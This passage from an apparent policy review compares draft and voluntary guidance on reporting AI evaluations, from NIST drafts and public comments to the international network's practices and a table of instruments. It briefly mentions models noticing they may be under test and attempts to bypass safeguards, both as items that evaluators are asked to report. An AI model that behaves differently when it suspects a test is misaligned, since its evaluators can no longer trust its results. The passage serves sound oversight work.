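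Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, argues that when only a few powerful people know the criteria, corruption becomes more likely, and so do mistakes that openness could prevent.

### NIST's drafts

NIST's public guidance is more detailed, but voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document uses the new name for NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

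The centre's main guidance on reporting is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In early December, NIST still listed no final version among the centre's updates.

The draft's third part covers analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 is about statistical analysis, including the variation between runs and between questions, which NIST AI 800-3 covers in more detail. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should share an evaluation's details and data, and consider reporting results for each item as well as totals. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims to fit the evidence.

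NIST does not plan to publish the comments it received, so the only public ones are those the commenters released themselves. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but wanted it to treat reliability as a separate objective from capability. They asked evaluators to report worst cases and the severity of failures, because an average can't distinguish an agent that returns a badly formatted answer from one that deletes a database. They also wanted claims to depend on how people will use the system, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks its work but inadequate otherwise.

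The Princeton researchers also found that mistakes in an answer key particularly distort measures of a model's confidence. If an agent confidently solves a task but the key is wrong, the evaluator will record the agent as overconfident. When they removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, these measures improved for nearly every agent. An evaluator who publishes a confidence measure therefore needs to publish the key's error rate too.

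The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) draws attention to the needs of readers without technical training, as evaluation results begin to inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer that sees "83% ± 7" may not realise that the margin excludes variation due to the choice of prompt or scaffold.

Another draft, from July 2026, is NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which proposes templates for describing models and datasets, including test sets. NIST intends to submit the final text to the international standards process. A provider that claims to follow the templates has to fill in only the identifying details. Evaluation is optional in both templates, so a document could conform fully without mentioning any tests.

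Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates flexible so that they would suit every kind of model. Anyone can write a stricter "profile" for a particular use, and the profile may make optional fields compulsory. A profile for frontier models could require the evaluation field and add subfields for elicitation and uncertainty.

The template's definition of a model is a larger problem for safety reports. It covers only the architecture and parameters, so it excludes classifiers that screen the model's input or output. Under this definition, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, although their different safeguards can give them very different scores on GPQA Diamond. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems for later because they considered documentation practices for systems less mature, and they asked reviewers how to widen the scope.

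The US centre has also produced a template for evaluation reports. ISED cites it as an example and expects such templates to become more common, but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming. In November 2026 the centre addressed uplift studies in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### The international network's document

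The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first list of agreed practices in February, based partly on a meeting in San Diego. Longer guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

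*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It gives advice on elicitation and on naming the provider, and asks evaluators to record the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. It also asks them to keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it, and to label each log as a trial, a tuning run or a final run. An auditor could then use the labels to check whether the published score came from the planned final run or from a lucky earlier one.

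Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on, any attempts to bypass them and the effects. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it affects the validity of those results.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, assessments that need specialist expertise, tests of how a model tends to behave, or uplift studies. It also doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol, and the work of Rabanser and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. Many of its practices apply to agents, but evaluators need other sources for advice on describing scaffolds and isolation. The network also doesn't say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, so a small organisation could skip the expensive ones and still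 think it had followed the guidance.

### Which details each instrument covers

The table compares the instruments on six details. The AI Act and the two state laws don't mention simulators, elicitation, statistical uncertainty or example items. The Code of Practice adds elicitation and example items for companies that follow it. Vehicle rules require evidence that a simulator is credible, but none of the instruments explicitly requires a developer to state a simulator's parameter ranges.

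| Instrument | Dataset | Simulator or environment | Model version | Elicitation | Uncertainty | Example items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (binding) | Origin, size, selection and cleaning of test data | Not named | Release date only | Not named | Limitations, but no margin of error | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Tests and tasks | Evaluation settings, but no parameter ranges | Versions and score comparisons | Required | No margin of error named | Five random samples per relevant evaluation |
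| SB 53 (binding) | Not named | Not named | Release date only | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Not named | Not named | Not named for tests | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| US federal framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Evaluation details and data | Protocol settings | Part of the evaluation details | Protocol settings | Statistical analysis of variation | Item-level results and transcripts encouraged |
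| NIST documentation templates (voluntary draft) | Optional | Not named | Identifying details required | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| International network (voluntary) | Content, quality and splits | Agent environments left to other guidance | Version and provider | Every round of changes | Confidence intervals or similar | Full logs kept, publication not required |
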